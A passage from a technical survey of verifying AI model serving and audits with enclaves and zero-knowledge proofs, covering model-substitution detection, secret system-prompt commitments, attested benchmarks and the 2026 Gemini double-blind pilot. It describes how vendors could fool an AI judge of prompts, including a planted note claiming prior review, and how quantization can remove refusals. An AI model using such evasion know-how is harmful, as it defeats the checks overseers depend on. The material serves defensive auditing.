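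Honest rounding errors are nearly always small. When the team ran Llama 3 70B at its normal 16-bit precision, the distance from the reference exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 0.017% of tokens. At 8-bit precision the figure was 1.7%, and when they substituted the much smaller Llama 3 8B it was 11%. The auditor therefore flags a request if too many of its tokens are far from the reference. The flagging rates below are ranges over three sets of test questions:

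| Advertised model | What the provider did instead | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Served the 8B model | 42% to 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Served the 14B model | 96% to 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | Used 8-bit precision | 5.3% to 9.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Used 8-bit precision | 1.3% to 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Used 8-bit precision | 2.0% to 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Used 8-bit precision | 3.0% to 10.3% |

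These rates determine how many random checks it takes to catch a cheating provider. If the provider cheats on a fraction p of requests and a check flags a dishonest one with probability d, then k checks produce at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − pd)^k. When p is 10%, a 95% chance of a flag takes about 70 checks if the provider substitutes the smaller Llama model (d = 42%), but about 2,300 if it uses the 8-bit version that is hardest to detect (d = 1.3%).

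The auditor also has to allow for false alarms. Guo and colleagues' tests flagged no honest requests, so they extrapolated from the shape of the data to estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 would be flagged. They propose running 3,000 audits a day and tolerating up to three flags, which gives an honest provider less than a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on any day. If a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and only 1% of those are detectable, it has at least a 30% chance of failing each day and would almost certainly fail within a month.

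Keeping the records reduces the provider's throughput by 0.3% to 1%. An audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. At 400 times, 3,000 audits a day take as long as 1.2 million ordinary requests. That would add about 0.1% to the workload of a service with a billion requests a day, but would more than double the workload of one with a million.

The paper presents IMMACULATE as a method that needs no trusted hardware, but in the prototype the "proof" is a calculation inside an Intel TDX enclave. This is cheaper than running the whole service in enclaves, because the provider can use any GPUs for its normal work. But the auditor has to trust Intel, and the provider may own the machine. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the dependence on the enclave, though the reference model would probably have to use integer arithmetic. The integer models in Sable and FlashProve disagree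 with their originals on 7% to 14% of tokens, which could hide the subtle signs that a provider is secretly serving an 8-bit version of the model.

Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats only to save or make money, that it cheats on at least a tenth of requests, and that it can't recognise the auditor. The first excludes a provider willing to pay extra to serve a different model, such as one with a political slant. The last requires some effort from the auditor, since a provider could easily spot questions from well-known test sets.

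### Adding a secret system prompt

In most of these systems, the customer sees the whole input. An agent's input also includes its system prompt, which the operator can commit to separately. If s is the prompt and t its salt, the operator proves that it knows w, r, s and t for which

c₁ = Commit(w; r), c₂ = Commit(s; t) and y = f(w, s, x),

where f places the prompt before the customer's message and runs the model on both. As before, the salt matters more for the prompt than for the weights. With separate commitments, the operator can change the prompt while c₁ stays the same, so customers know that the weights have not changed.

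The purchasing agent's owner could use such a proof instead of the enclave described earlier to show each vendor that the agent's offers came from the prompt in c₂. Like the enclave's server program, the procedure f has to account for everything the model reads. The proof should also hide the prompt's length, which might reveal that the operator had added a clause.

Song's FlashProve-Next comes closest to implementing this. A single public identifier commits to the weights and, through a separate part, to the hidden prompts, templates and sampling key. Each proof opens the prompt part in full internally, without revealing it to the customer. Song pads the prompts to a fixed length and, to stop users from passing off text as system instructions, allows control tokens only in the parts of the input reserved for them. When the prompt changes, the provider can keep the commitment to the weights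 and recompute only the small prompt part, but for now it must also repeat the otherwise one-time proof that the identifier is well formed. That proof took about an hour for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

The prompt mechanism has a full specification and a mathematical security argument, and the prototype has produced proofs for Qwen3-0.6B, taking 450 seconds each on one GPU. But Song has not yet proved that the newest version of the prover is zero-knowledge, so an operator can't rely on it to keep a prompt secret. No commercial service appears to offer such proofs. Agents are harder to handle because they call the model many times and use other software in between. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole agent run at once, and took 99.74 seconds to prove one by a coding assistant.

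## Benchmark scores bound to hidden weights: the Attestable Audits prototype

A developer that finds zero-knowledge proofs too slow can have an enclave run a benchmark on its secret weights and sign the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at the University of Cambridge. (Imamura's similarly named *Attestable Audit* is a separate design.) The Cambridge protocol also hides the test from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on the questions. It then links the score to the running service, so that users can check whether the service is using the weights that were tested.

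The auditor shows its test code and questions to a regulator but not to the developer, and the developer doesn't show its weights to anyone. Both rely on rented machines whose owner they don't trust.

### From secret weights to a signed score

At every stage, the parties check a new enclave's attestation before sending it their encrypted secrets, much as in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design. The stages are:

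1. **Quantize.** This stage is optional. The developer sends its full weights to an enclave, which stores each weight with fewer bits, a process called quantization. The enclave publishes an attestation containing the digests of both versions and returns the smaller model, encrypted, to the developer.
2. **Test.** The developer sends the smaller model to another enclave, and the auditor sends its code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that stops the auditor's code or the model's from interfering with the measurements. It publishes one overall result and an attestation that ties this result to the digests of the model and the test.
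3. **Serve.** A third enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's digest doesn't match. Otherwise it answers the user's encrypted prompts. With each answer comes an attestation that covers the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The attestations from the first two stages go into a transparency log. A user who receives a harmful answer can show it to the regulator and prove that it came from a model that passed the audit. Each session runs in a fresh enclave with cleared memory, so no data from one user's prompts remains for the next user.

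The paper's text describes an attestation that covers the test result, but in the pseudocode for the test stage, the enclave signs only the digests of the model and the test, then publishes the result separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode, the machine's owner could change a score from 51 to 91 on its way to the log without invalidating any signature, and the serving enclave could then send every user the false score. Including the result in the signed data would prevent this.

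The digests also have no salt. This is safe if the test questions are unpublished, but if the auditor used a public benchmark with its standard scoring code, the developer could hash likely combinations of benchmark and code until one matched, then train on those questions before the next audit.

### What the prototype cost and scored

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had only CPU cores and limited memory, so the researchers reduced the weights to 4 bits each. For comparison, they ran the 4-bit model outside an enclave and the 16-bit model on an Nvidia L40S GPU. In each setting, the model answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: the general-knowledge test MMLU; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic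 replies.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
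| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Running the audit in an enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as four ordinary processor cores outside an enclave, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). The paper's introduction gives 21.7 as the ratio between the enclave and the GPU. Elsewhere the paper says that using an enclave doubles the cost, which fits a comparison with the eight-core machine that rents for the same hourly price.

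Very little of the extra cost comes from the enclave's protections, which slowed the model by only 10% on the same number of cores. The price per token doubled mainly because the team had to rent a larger machine and could give the enclave only half of its cores. The remaining factor of about 22 comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with a GPU could reduce the total to about five times the cost of ordinary GPU inference. At the prototype's speed, a 200-token answer takes nearly two minutes, which could be acceptable for an audit but is too slow for most chat users.

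The 4-bit model's MMLU score ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three settings without a GPU. The team attributes such differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. A developer that could repeat the audit and disclose only the best result might gain a few points.

The scoring rule made a bigger difference. The enclave's score rises from 51.4% to 57.4% if the auditor excludes replies the scoring code couldn't interpret. The attestation therefore has to identify the test code as well as the questions. Even then, a user who sees only a digest of the code can't tell which scoring rule the code applies and has to rely on the regulator, who has read it.

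Llama's weights are public, so anyone could have obtained these scores by downloading the model and running the benchmarks. The prototype tested the mechanism, but not whether a company would trust it with valuable secret weights. Such a company would have to trust Amazon, which supplies the Nitro technology and runs the data centres. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but increases the risk to the weights, because a flaw in any one enclave could leak them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a later trial with secret weights, those of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

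### When the tested model is not the one in service

In the serving stage, the developer may load the full model even though the audit tested only its 4-bit version. Schnabl and colleagues offer this as a convenience and call the audit of the smaller model a "valid approximation". The attestation from the quantization stage proves that an enclave made the 4-bit version from the full model by a known procedure, but not that the two models behave alike.

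In the prototype's results, the full model scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the 4-bit model in the enclave, partly because of differences in precision and partly because the two set-ups allowed different amounts of text. A user of the full model would therefore have received a genuine attestation with a score that was too low for that model.

An error in that direction does little harm, but a safety score could be wrong in the other direction. The team compared versions of the model with 2, 4 and 8 bits per weight and found 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500 each. They tentatively conclude that quantization hardly affects toxicity. But with so few toxic replies, the true rate for each version could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 4%.

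*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) makes a larger comparison, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in many quantized formats. In nine cases, text quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine involved two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison, changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points, although Kadadekar still judged one of the six models unfit to deploy in it. Other research is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites evidence that moderate quantization can make a model harder to jailbreak, and that larger models behave more consistently across methods.

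If a developer tests the quantized model and serves the full one, any refusals lost to quantization make the served model look less safe than it is. The danger is that quantization removes harmful behaviour that the full model still has. Kadadekar cites an attack in which quantization activates harmful behaviour that the full model suppresses, and a dishonest developer might try to reverse it. Because quantization rounds the weights, many different full models produce the same 4-bit file, so a good score for that file does not show that all of them are safe.

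Users can detect this problem by comparing digests. If the served model's digest appears in the quantization record but not in the test record, that model was not tested. The developer can avoid the problem by serving the 4-bit model, which the protocol also allows, or by having the auditor test the full model.

### Testing the full model on a GPU

To test a full-size language model at a reasonable speed, the auditor needs an enclave that includes a GPU. *PAL\*M*, published in January 2026, describes a working system that combines an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The H100 has 94 GB of memory, enough for the full 15 GB of Llama-3.1-8B, a model the Cambridge team had to shrink.

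The idea goes back to *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), which attested the accuracy of small classifiers, all under 15 million parameters, inside Intel SGX enclaves. An enclave ran the test and signed the accuracy together with digests of the model and the test data, which added at most 0.35% to the running time. *Laminator* also showed how to chain attestations. If one attestation ties a model to an accuracy, another ties an answer to the same model, and a trusted organisation certifies the test data, a customer can conclude that the answer came from a model with that accuracy on a recognised test.

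*PAL\*M* extends this to generative models, and its attestations cover most of a model's life:

| Stage | Operation | What the attestation ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Preprocessing | The original and processed datasets |
| Data | Measuring a distribution, such as word lengths | The dataset and the result |
| Data | Linking digests | Two kinds of digest of the same dataset |
| Model | Training | The data, settings, architecture and trained weights |
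| Model | Fine-tuning, quantization or other changes to the weights | The old weights, the method and the new weights |
| Model | Evaluation | The weights, the test data and the score |
| Use | One answer | The weights, the prompt and the answer |
| Use | A chat session | The weights, the latest prompt and answer, and the conversation so far |

The evaluation record includes a digest of the score, which Schnabl and colleagues' pseudocode leaves out. It also includes a digest of the tokenizer, because a different tokenizer would give the model different input. The GPU adds its own attestation, so a verifier would notice if the machine's owner had used a GPU without the protections.

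The quantization example in *PAL\*M* uses AWQ, one of the methods that sharply reduced refusals in Kadadekar's tests. A developer could therefore have a valid attestation that it derived a model from a well-behaved original, even if the new model refused far fewer harmful requests.

#### Hashing test data that stays on the disk

Machine-learning software often reads a large dataset from the disk as it goes, instead of loading it into memory first. The machine's owner controls the disk, so it could supply the real test questions when the enclave hashes them and easier ones when the test begins. *PAL\*M* avoids this by hashing each record as the program uses it. Because programs often read records in random order, the system combines their hashes by multiplication:

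digest = h(d₁, 1) · h(d₂, 2) · … · h(dₙ, n),

where dᵢ is record i, h turns a record and its position into a large number, and the multiplication is modulo a large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the digest. Replacing a question does, and so does swapping two, because each hash includes the record's position. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once.

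#### The overhead

According to the abstract, the attestations add less than 11% to the running time of common operations. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Time without attestation | Time with attestation | Overhead, as share of the longer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, data in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.5% |
| MMLU, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.2% |
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
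| Quantization | 774 s | 813 s | 4.8% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 11.4% |
| Single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% |

Two of the common operations slightly exceed 11%, and the single prompt took three times as long with attestation as without. Most of that time went into hashing the weights, which took about 27 seconds regardless of how many prompts followed. A server can avoid repeating this step by hashing the weights once at startup, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. These figures exclude the overhead of running in TDX, because the runs without attestation used the same protected machine.

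The relevant result for an auditor is that the GPU enclave finished the whole MMLU benchmark on the full 16-bit model in under nine minutes, even with the data on disk. Larger models may need several GPUs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still considered enclaves better suited to single-GPU work than to verifying the largest training runs. But Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors can also protect the links between GPUs, so auditors should be able to test bigger models without shrinking them.

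*Cove* provides reusable building blocks for attested audits, so developers and auditors don't have to design a new protocol for every combination of parties and secrets. Its open-source version has run a confidential benchmark on Intel TDX.

#### What the formal verification covers

*PAL\*M* checked its protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker break a stated security goal. The modeled attacker controls the network, the disk and the software that manages the virtual machines. The checks established that this attacker can't learn the signing keys or forge a report, and that a verifier accepts a report only if the measured program produced the stated output from the stated inputs. The checks cover data held in memory and on disk, with public and private outputs. *PAL\*M* proved one property of the multiplied digests by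 hand.

The proof assumes that the processor, the GPU and the chip maker's attestation software work as intended. It excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail and side channels, which leak information through, for example, timing or power use. It also treats the benchmark as an abstract function, so a script that marked every answer correct would satisfy the protocol. Someone therefore has to read the script before approving its measurement. Duddu and colleagues note that attestations in their own system likewise guarantee that a computation took place, but not that it was the right one.

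The model also does not cover guessing an output from its hash. *PAL\*M* lets a developer keep an output private and release only the hash. If that output is a benchmark score, the developer would have to add a salt before hashing, because a percentage with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values.

### What a score says about an answer

Suppose a developer tests its full model in one enclave and then serves the same model from another. A user who checks the signatures and digests can verify the test score of the weights she is using, without seeing the weights or taking the developer's word for the score. If the developer later substitutes different weights, their digest will not match the test record, and the serving enclave will refuse to load them.

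The word "now" depends on a digest the enclave computed when it loaded the weights. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis that also presents PAL\*M, warns that this kind of attestation can't detect an attacker who corrupts the weights in memory afterwards. So the user must also trust that the serving program has no flaw that would allow this.

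The score also depends on the instructions the model received during the test. For ToxicChat, the Cambridge team used a system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant. A company could serve the same weights with a secret prompt telling the model to sell aggressively, and the weights' digest would still match. In the Cambridge design, the attestation for each answer covers the user's prompt but has no separate entry for hidden instructions. To give a model with a secret prompt a meaningful score, the auditor would have to test the weights and the prompt together, and both the test record and the answers would need to carry the same salted commitment to that prompt.

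## Certifying hidden code and weights without trusting the vendor

A benchmark score shows how a model did on a test, but some of a customer's questions depend on the contents of a confidential file. For example, she may want to know whether the system prompt instructs the vendor's sales agent to promote products from a manufacturer that pays the vendor. A person or program has to read the prompt to find out, and the vendor won't let her read it herself.

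### An auditor's signed statement

The simplest arrangement is for an outside auditor to read the prompt under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor gives the auditor the prompt and the salt. The auditor recomputes the commitment c, compares it with the one the vendor has published, reads the text and signs a certificate:

Sign(auditor's key; c, property, method, date).

The property might be "contains no instruction to favour a manufacturer", and the method might be "two people read the whole text". The customer checks the signature and confirms that the agent's attestation includes the same c.

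The auditor itself has to recompute c. Otherwise, the vendor could show the auditor a harmless prompt and get a certificate for a different one. The certificate includes the audit method because a quick search for brand names justifies less confidence than a careful reading.

The customer now depends on the auditor instead of the vendor. She has to trust that the auditor is competent, did the work it describes, keeps its signing key safe and would fail a paying client. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann et al., 2006) notes that certifiers are commonly liable only for intentional misbehaviour, so a customer may have no claim against an auditor that missed something unintentionally. The vendor has to trust the auditor too, because anyone who holds the prompt and the salt can leak the price floor and prove that it is genuine.

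Publishing the certificates would make careless auditors easier to catch. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors enter signed statements about source code in a transparency log and link them to published audit standards. Hardware and software makers would add revocation notices to the same log when they discover flaws. A customer's software could then require recent proof that an auditor had approved the code and that no revocation notice applied to it.

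An auditor can read a prompt in minutes, but reading a large program might take weeks, and the vendor may release a new version in that time. Nobody can judge weights by reading them, so the auditor has to run tests.

### From identity to behaviour

The idea of attesting what a program does, instead of which program it is, goes back to two papers from 2004. Both responded to plans to put security chips in ordinary computers. These chips would let a website or film distributor find out exactly what software a customer was running.

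Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, objected that a program's hash gives no information about its behaviour. They also argued that lists of approved hashes would become unmanageable, because users install different combinations of patches, each with a different hash. They proposed a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that runs other programs and can inspect them as they run. A remote party sends it analysis code, and the virtual machine runs the code and attests to the result. For instance, a project that uses volunteers' computers for scientific calculations could first test whether each machine does arithmetic correctly.

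Letting the remote party write the test works less well when the program contains a secret. A customer could find a secret price floor by testing whether it is below $50,000, then repeatedly halving the range. Seventeen yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole-dollar floor up to $100,000. The vendor therefore has to approve each test and limit what the answer can reveal.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble worried that film and music companies would use attestation to shut out Linux and other less common systems. In their scheme, a trusted third party examines a configuration and certifies that it has a property, such as keeping programs isolated. The computer then attests only to that property. Both sides have to trust the third party completely, although Sadeghi and Stüble wanted its misbehaviour to be detectable.

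Chen and colleagues turned this into the first full cryptographic protocol. The third party signs a configuration's digest together with a property. The security chip measures the running configuration but signs a Pedersen commitment to the digest instead of the digest itself. The computer then proves in zero knowledge that the committed digest has a valid certificate for that property. It can also prove that the digest is not on a list of revoked configurations.

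The verifier learns that some certified configuration is running, but not which one. A vendor could therefore change its prompt without customers noticing, as long as an auditor had certified every version. That would prevent customers from inferring anything from the timing of a change, but they would also lose the evidence that their agent is the same one as last week.

Duddu and colleagues later applied property attestation to machine learning so that outsiders could check the claims in model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models.

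### Replacing the auditor with public software

Chen and colleagues' protocol still relies on an auditor to inspect the configuration and sign every certificate. Imamura points out that the signature doesn't prove that any inspection took place. His October 2026 design replaces the auditor with an audit program that anyone can read. The program runs in an enclave, and only it can read the vendor's secret.

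When the secret is source code, the vendor needs two certificates, because audit tools work best on source code but an attestation contains the measurement of the compiled program. The vendor sends its source code and build settings to a public build program running in an enclave. This program compiles the code and issues a build certificate. The vendor also sends the source code to the audit program, along with any private material the audit requires, and receives an audit certificate. Each certificate consists of a list of values and an attestation report containing the hash of that list.

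| Value | Build certificate | Audit certificate | Running program's attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the source code | Yes | Yes | |
| Digest of the build settings | Yes | Yes | |
| Measurement of the finished program | Yes | | Yes |
| Digest of private material for the audit | | Yes | |
| Audit settings, in full | | Yes | |
| Verdict, in full | | Yes | |

The customer's verifier connects them as follows:

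1. It checks the running program's attestation and notes the measurement.
2. It calculates the measurement of the public build program for itself, and checks that a genuine enclave running that program signed the build certificate.
3. It does the same for the audit program and the audit certificate.
4. It checks that both certificates contain the same digests of the source code and the build settings, and that the measurement in the build certificate matches the one from step 1.

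If the vendor had one program audited and built another, the source digests would differ. The build settings matter because the same source code can produce different programs. For example, a vendor might turn a recording feature off for the audit and on for the version it sells. The comparison with the running program shows whether the vendor built an approved program but ran a different one.

The vendor can use the same two certificates for every copy of the program. The program itself can run outside an enclave, on any machine that reliably measures its software, but the customer then also depends on that machine's protections.

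A compiler that inserted a backdoor would defeat all these checks, as would an audit tool designed to overlook certain code. Imamura therefore requires the build and audit programs to be open to inspection. The customer no longer has to trust an auditor's honesty, but someone still has to examine the tools.

### Building secret code

The build certificate comes from Hugenroth and colleagues, who used enclaves to build large projects, including the Clang compiler, without changing the source code. The enclaves took 42 seconds to start and made builds about 14% slower, or up to 68% slower with stricter protections.

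Those protections include a sandbox inside the enclave. Source code usually comes with scripts that run during the build, and a dishonest vendor could write one that interferes with the software recording the digests. The enclave keeps out the machine's owner but doesn't protect that software from a script running inside the enclave. An audit that runs the vendor's code needs a sandbox for the same reason.

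*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source build system of the same name for AMD and Intel enclaves. In its option for secret source code, the vendor checks the enclave's attestation before sending it the encrypted code. This protects the vendor well, but the inner sandbox, which matters to a customer who distrusts the vendor, is still only planned.

Kettle's build record also reveals more than Imamura's. The customer needs the complete record to check its hash, and the record lists the code repository and the name and version of each outside library the program uses. An attacker could look for known flaws in those versions.

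Another problem is that Kettle identifies source code by digests from Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Git uses SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have found collisions, meaning different files with the same digest. If the audit certificate used these digests too, a vendor that could create such a pair could have the harmless file audited and the other one built. Arko and Asad record two Git digests to make this harder, one for the commit and one for the file tree. But Git calculates both from the digests of the individual files, so swapping one file in the pair for the other would change neither. Hashing every file with a stronger function, which they suggest as a future improvement, would solve this.

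*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the build instead, but Imamura considers them impractical for work as heavy as a full software build or an AI audit on a GPU.

### A private model behind a public server

In one of Imamura's examples, a vendor runs secret weights on an open-source server inside an enclave. The weights need no build certificate, because the audit program examines the same file that the server loads. The audit program runs in an enclave with a GPU and tests how well the model resists prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text to make the model disobey its operator. The audit certificate contains the digest of the weights and the score.

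When a customer connects, she compares the digest in the certificate with the digest the measured server reports for the weights it loaded. If the two match, the score applies to those weights.

The Cambridge prototype in the previous section connects a score to a running model in much the same way, but it keeps the test secret. Imamura makes the audit settings public, so the customer can read the test questions and scoring rules instead of relying on a regulator. But this also lets the vendor train its model on the questions.

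### Secret agent code

An agent's code determines which tools the model can use and where the customer's information goes. Suppose a customer tells the sales agent her budget and wants assurance that the agent won't pass it to anyone else. The audit program could run a taint analysis, which marks the budget as confidential and traces every path it could take through the code. The verdict would show whether any path leads to an outside connection.

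Different audit tools support different conclusions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, can show only that the program didn't fail on the inputs tried. A formal proof can establish that a property holds for every input, given the proof's stated assumptions. The vendor can submit such a proof privately to the audit program, and the customer then learns what it proves without seeing the proof or the code.

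An audit of the code doesn't cover everything the program loads later. Imamura gives the example of a shared library on the host machine, which can change without changing the program's own measurement, so the machine's attestation has to cover such libraries separately. For an agent, the most important thing loaded later is often the system prompt. If the code downloads a new prompt every morning, the customer can learn little from a clean code audit about how the agent will treat her.

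### Checks on a secret prompt

Imamura's design can take any kind of file, including an application's settings, so with one change it should also work for a system prompt. The certificate contains an unsalted digest, and a prompt may be easy to guess, so the audit program should take the salt along with the prompt, recompute the commitment c and put c in the certificate instead. The agent's attestation has to contain the same c, so the vendor should keep the salt for as long as it uses the certificate.

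The verdict could also reveal the secret. Many audit tools quote the passages they flag, which helps a programmer but would publish part of the prompt. It is safer to limit the verdict to a fixed list of yes-or-no answers.

Ordinary software could check a prompt in several ways:

| Check | What a dishonest vendor could still do |
|---|---|
| A required sentence appears word for word | Add another sentence that cancels it |
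| No name from a public list of manufacturers appears | Describe the manufacturer without naming it |
| There are no web addresses, invisible characters or encoded passages | Write the instruction in plain language |
| The prompt matches a public template except in marked fields | Change only the values in those fields |

The template check is by far the strongest, especially if the fields can hold only numbers. It is also the most restrictive, because the vendor must publish nearly all of its prompt.

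If the whole prompt must stay secret, the audit program could include an AI judge, which would be a model with public weights. The public audit settings would contain the judge's question, such as "Does this prompt tell the agent to favour any manufacturer, directly or indirectly?" Unlike a word search, the judge might detect that "prefer the family firm from Leeds" refers to one particular company.

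Imamura takes the quality of the audit tools as given and leaves customers to decide how far to trust a verdict. Because the judge is public, a customer can test it on her own collection of fair and biased prompts and count its mistakes. That would give her an error rate for ordinary prompts, but a dishonest vendor can write a prompt specifically to fool the judge.

The vendor can also run the same judge on its own computer and reword a biased prompt until it passes. If the judge catches 95% of biased prompts and each rewording has an independent chance of getting through, then after 59 attempts the vendor has a 95% chance of finding a version that passes. A fixed random seed would prevent the vendor from getting a different verdict by resubmitting the same text, but not by changing a few words. It could also add a sentence aimed at the judge, such as a note that an earlier review found the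 text neutral.

A pass from an AI judge is therefore reasonable evidence that an honest vendor hasn't left in a biased instruction by mistake, but weak evidence that a dishonest vendor isn't hiding one.

The audit program could make deception harder by testing the agent as well as reading the prompt. It could run the vendor's model with the prompt, show the agent pairs of product descriptions, and then swap the manufacturers' names. If the agent keeps recommending the same manufacturer whichever product carries its name, it is favouring that manufacturer, however the prompt is worded. But a prompt that applied the bias only to orders above a certain amount could still pass if the test included no large orders.

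### What has been built

Imamura's prototype implements only a small part of the design. It audits a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave on a Microsoft Azure virtual machine. The enclave checks the script's syntax and runs Bandit, an open-source tool that looks for common security mistakes such as passwords written into the code. It writes the results and the script's SHA-384 digest to a file, and the hardware signs a hash of that file. Gramine, which lets ordinary programs run inside SGX, allowed the audit tools to run without changes to their algorithms.

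The file omits the audit settings, which the full design includes in the certificate. The customer can do without them only if they are fixed in the audit program, whose measurement she checks anyway.

The prototype produces the certificate but doesn't compile software or link the certificate to a running program, and Imamura did not implement the example with the private model. Other projects have working versions of the main missing parts, including Hugenroth and colleagues' build system and the GPU benchmarks in *PAL\*M*. Comparing the digests should be easier than building those parts.

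Bandit's result is also far from the assurance the customer in the opening example wants. A script that always recommended the sponsor's products would pass if its author had followed good security practice.

### Showing only the good results

A vendor can run many audits and present only the favorable certificates. If ten code scanners find problems and an eleventh finds none, the customer may see only the eleventh verdict, even though it is genuine. Imamura acknowledges this and advises customers to decide in advance which audit they require. The customers' software would specify the audit program, its settings and the result that counts as a pass.

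Few customers could write such a specification themselves, and a vendor wouldn't want to run a different audit for each of them. An industry body or regulator could publish a standard specification, like the audit standards that Hugenroth and colleagues propose linking to entries in their log.

Prescribing the audit stops a vendor from choosing an easy test, but the vendor can still keep changing its code or prompt until the result is good. This is welcome if the changes fix real problems, but the vendor may only be learning to fool the test. Requiring the enclave to log every failed audit would not expose this, because the vendor can practice by running the public audit program on its own computer. Secret test questions, as in the Cambridge design, make such practice harder.

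An outsider might also guess hidden inputs and check them against the digests in the certificates. A large body of source code is too unpredictable for this, as Imamura assumes, but the build settings have a separate digest and may be a short list of common options. An outsider could try likely combinations until one matched and learn which features the vendor had switched on. Salting the settings digest would prevent that, provided both certificates used the same salt.

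### When a certificate expires

Each certificate depends on the security of the enclave that issued it. When someone discovers a flaw in the enclave's firmware or microcode (the low-level software that controls the processor), the chip maker releases a fix and defines a new security level. Intel calls this process a TCB recovery, after the "trusted computing base", the components whose security everything else depends on. Once the chip maker revokes the old level, certificates issued under it fail verification, even if nobody exploited the flaw.

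The vendor then has to repeat the audit on an updated machine. It also has to rebuild the program, and many builds give a slightly different file each time. If the file differs, the new build certificate won't match the program already running, so the vendor has to install the new version everywhere. With a reproducible build, it only needs a new certificate. Intel describes ways for operators of verification services to allow a grace period for updates.

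A certificate's verdict can also become wrong after it is issued. If researchers find a serious hole in a library a month after the audit, the hardware is still secure and the signature is still valid. Imamura's certificates don't include a date, so the customer may not know whether the audit took place before or after the discovery. Recording each certificate in a transparency log would give it a date, and a revocation notice in the same log could warn her about the library. Sadeghi and Stüble considered giving certificates short lifetimes, but called this simple and unsatisfying.

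### Who should own the machine

The physical attack in the first section extracted attestation signing keys. A vendor that carried out a similar attack could sign any verdict it liked. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix. Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 to block the false attestations from one research team's demonstration. The update helps only if verifiers download the new lists, and Intel can't revoke a key it doesn't know was stolen.

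Imamura therefore recommends hosting the build and audit programs with a neutral third party that has no reason to forge certificates or steal the vendor's code. He considers cloud companies natural candidates because they guard their data centres closely and often keep the locations secret. But some of them also sell AI models, and a vendor might reasonably hesitate to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

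A neutral host protects the customer only if she can tell that the certificate came from that host. The checks in Imamura's design show that a genuine chip signed the certificate, but not where the chip was. A vendor could extract the signing key from a server in its own office and sign a false certificate that passes every check. The customer's verifier should also require proof that the signing machine belongs to the neutral host, for example by looking it up in a public list of that host's machines. Apple keeps such a record for the Google servers that run Private Cloud Compute.

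## Outside tests of undisclosed weights: the Gemini pilot of 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outside organisations tested one of its secret models inside enclaves. The evaluators could not see the weights, and the set-up was meant to keep their questions from Google. However, the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the host was not neutral.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive member of Google's 2025 model family. AVERI, a US non-profit that works to make outside audits of leading AI companies normal practice, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. Google and the testers coordinated through PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind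 AI evaluations*, present the pilot as the first of its kind for a proprietary model of this class. "Double-blind" means that neither side sees the other's secret.

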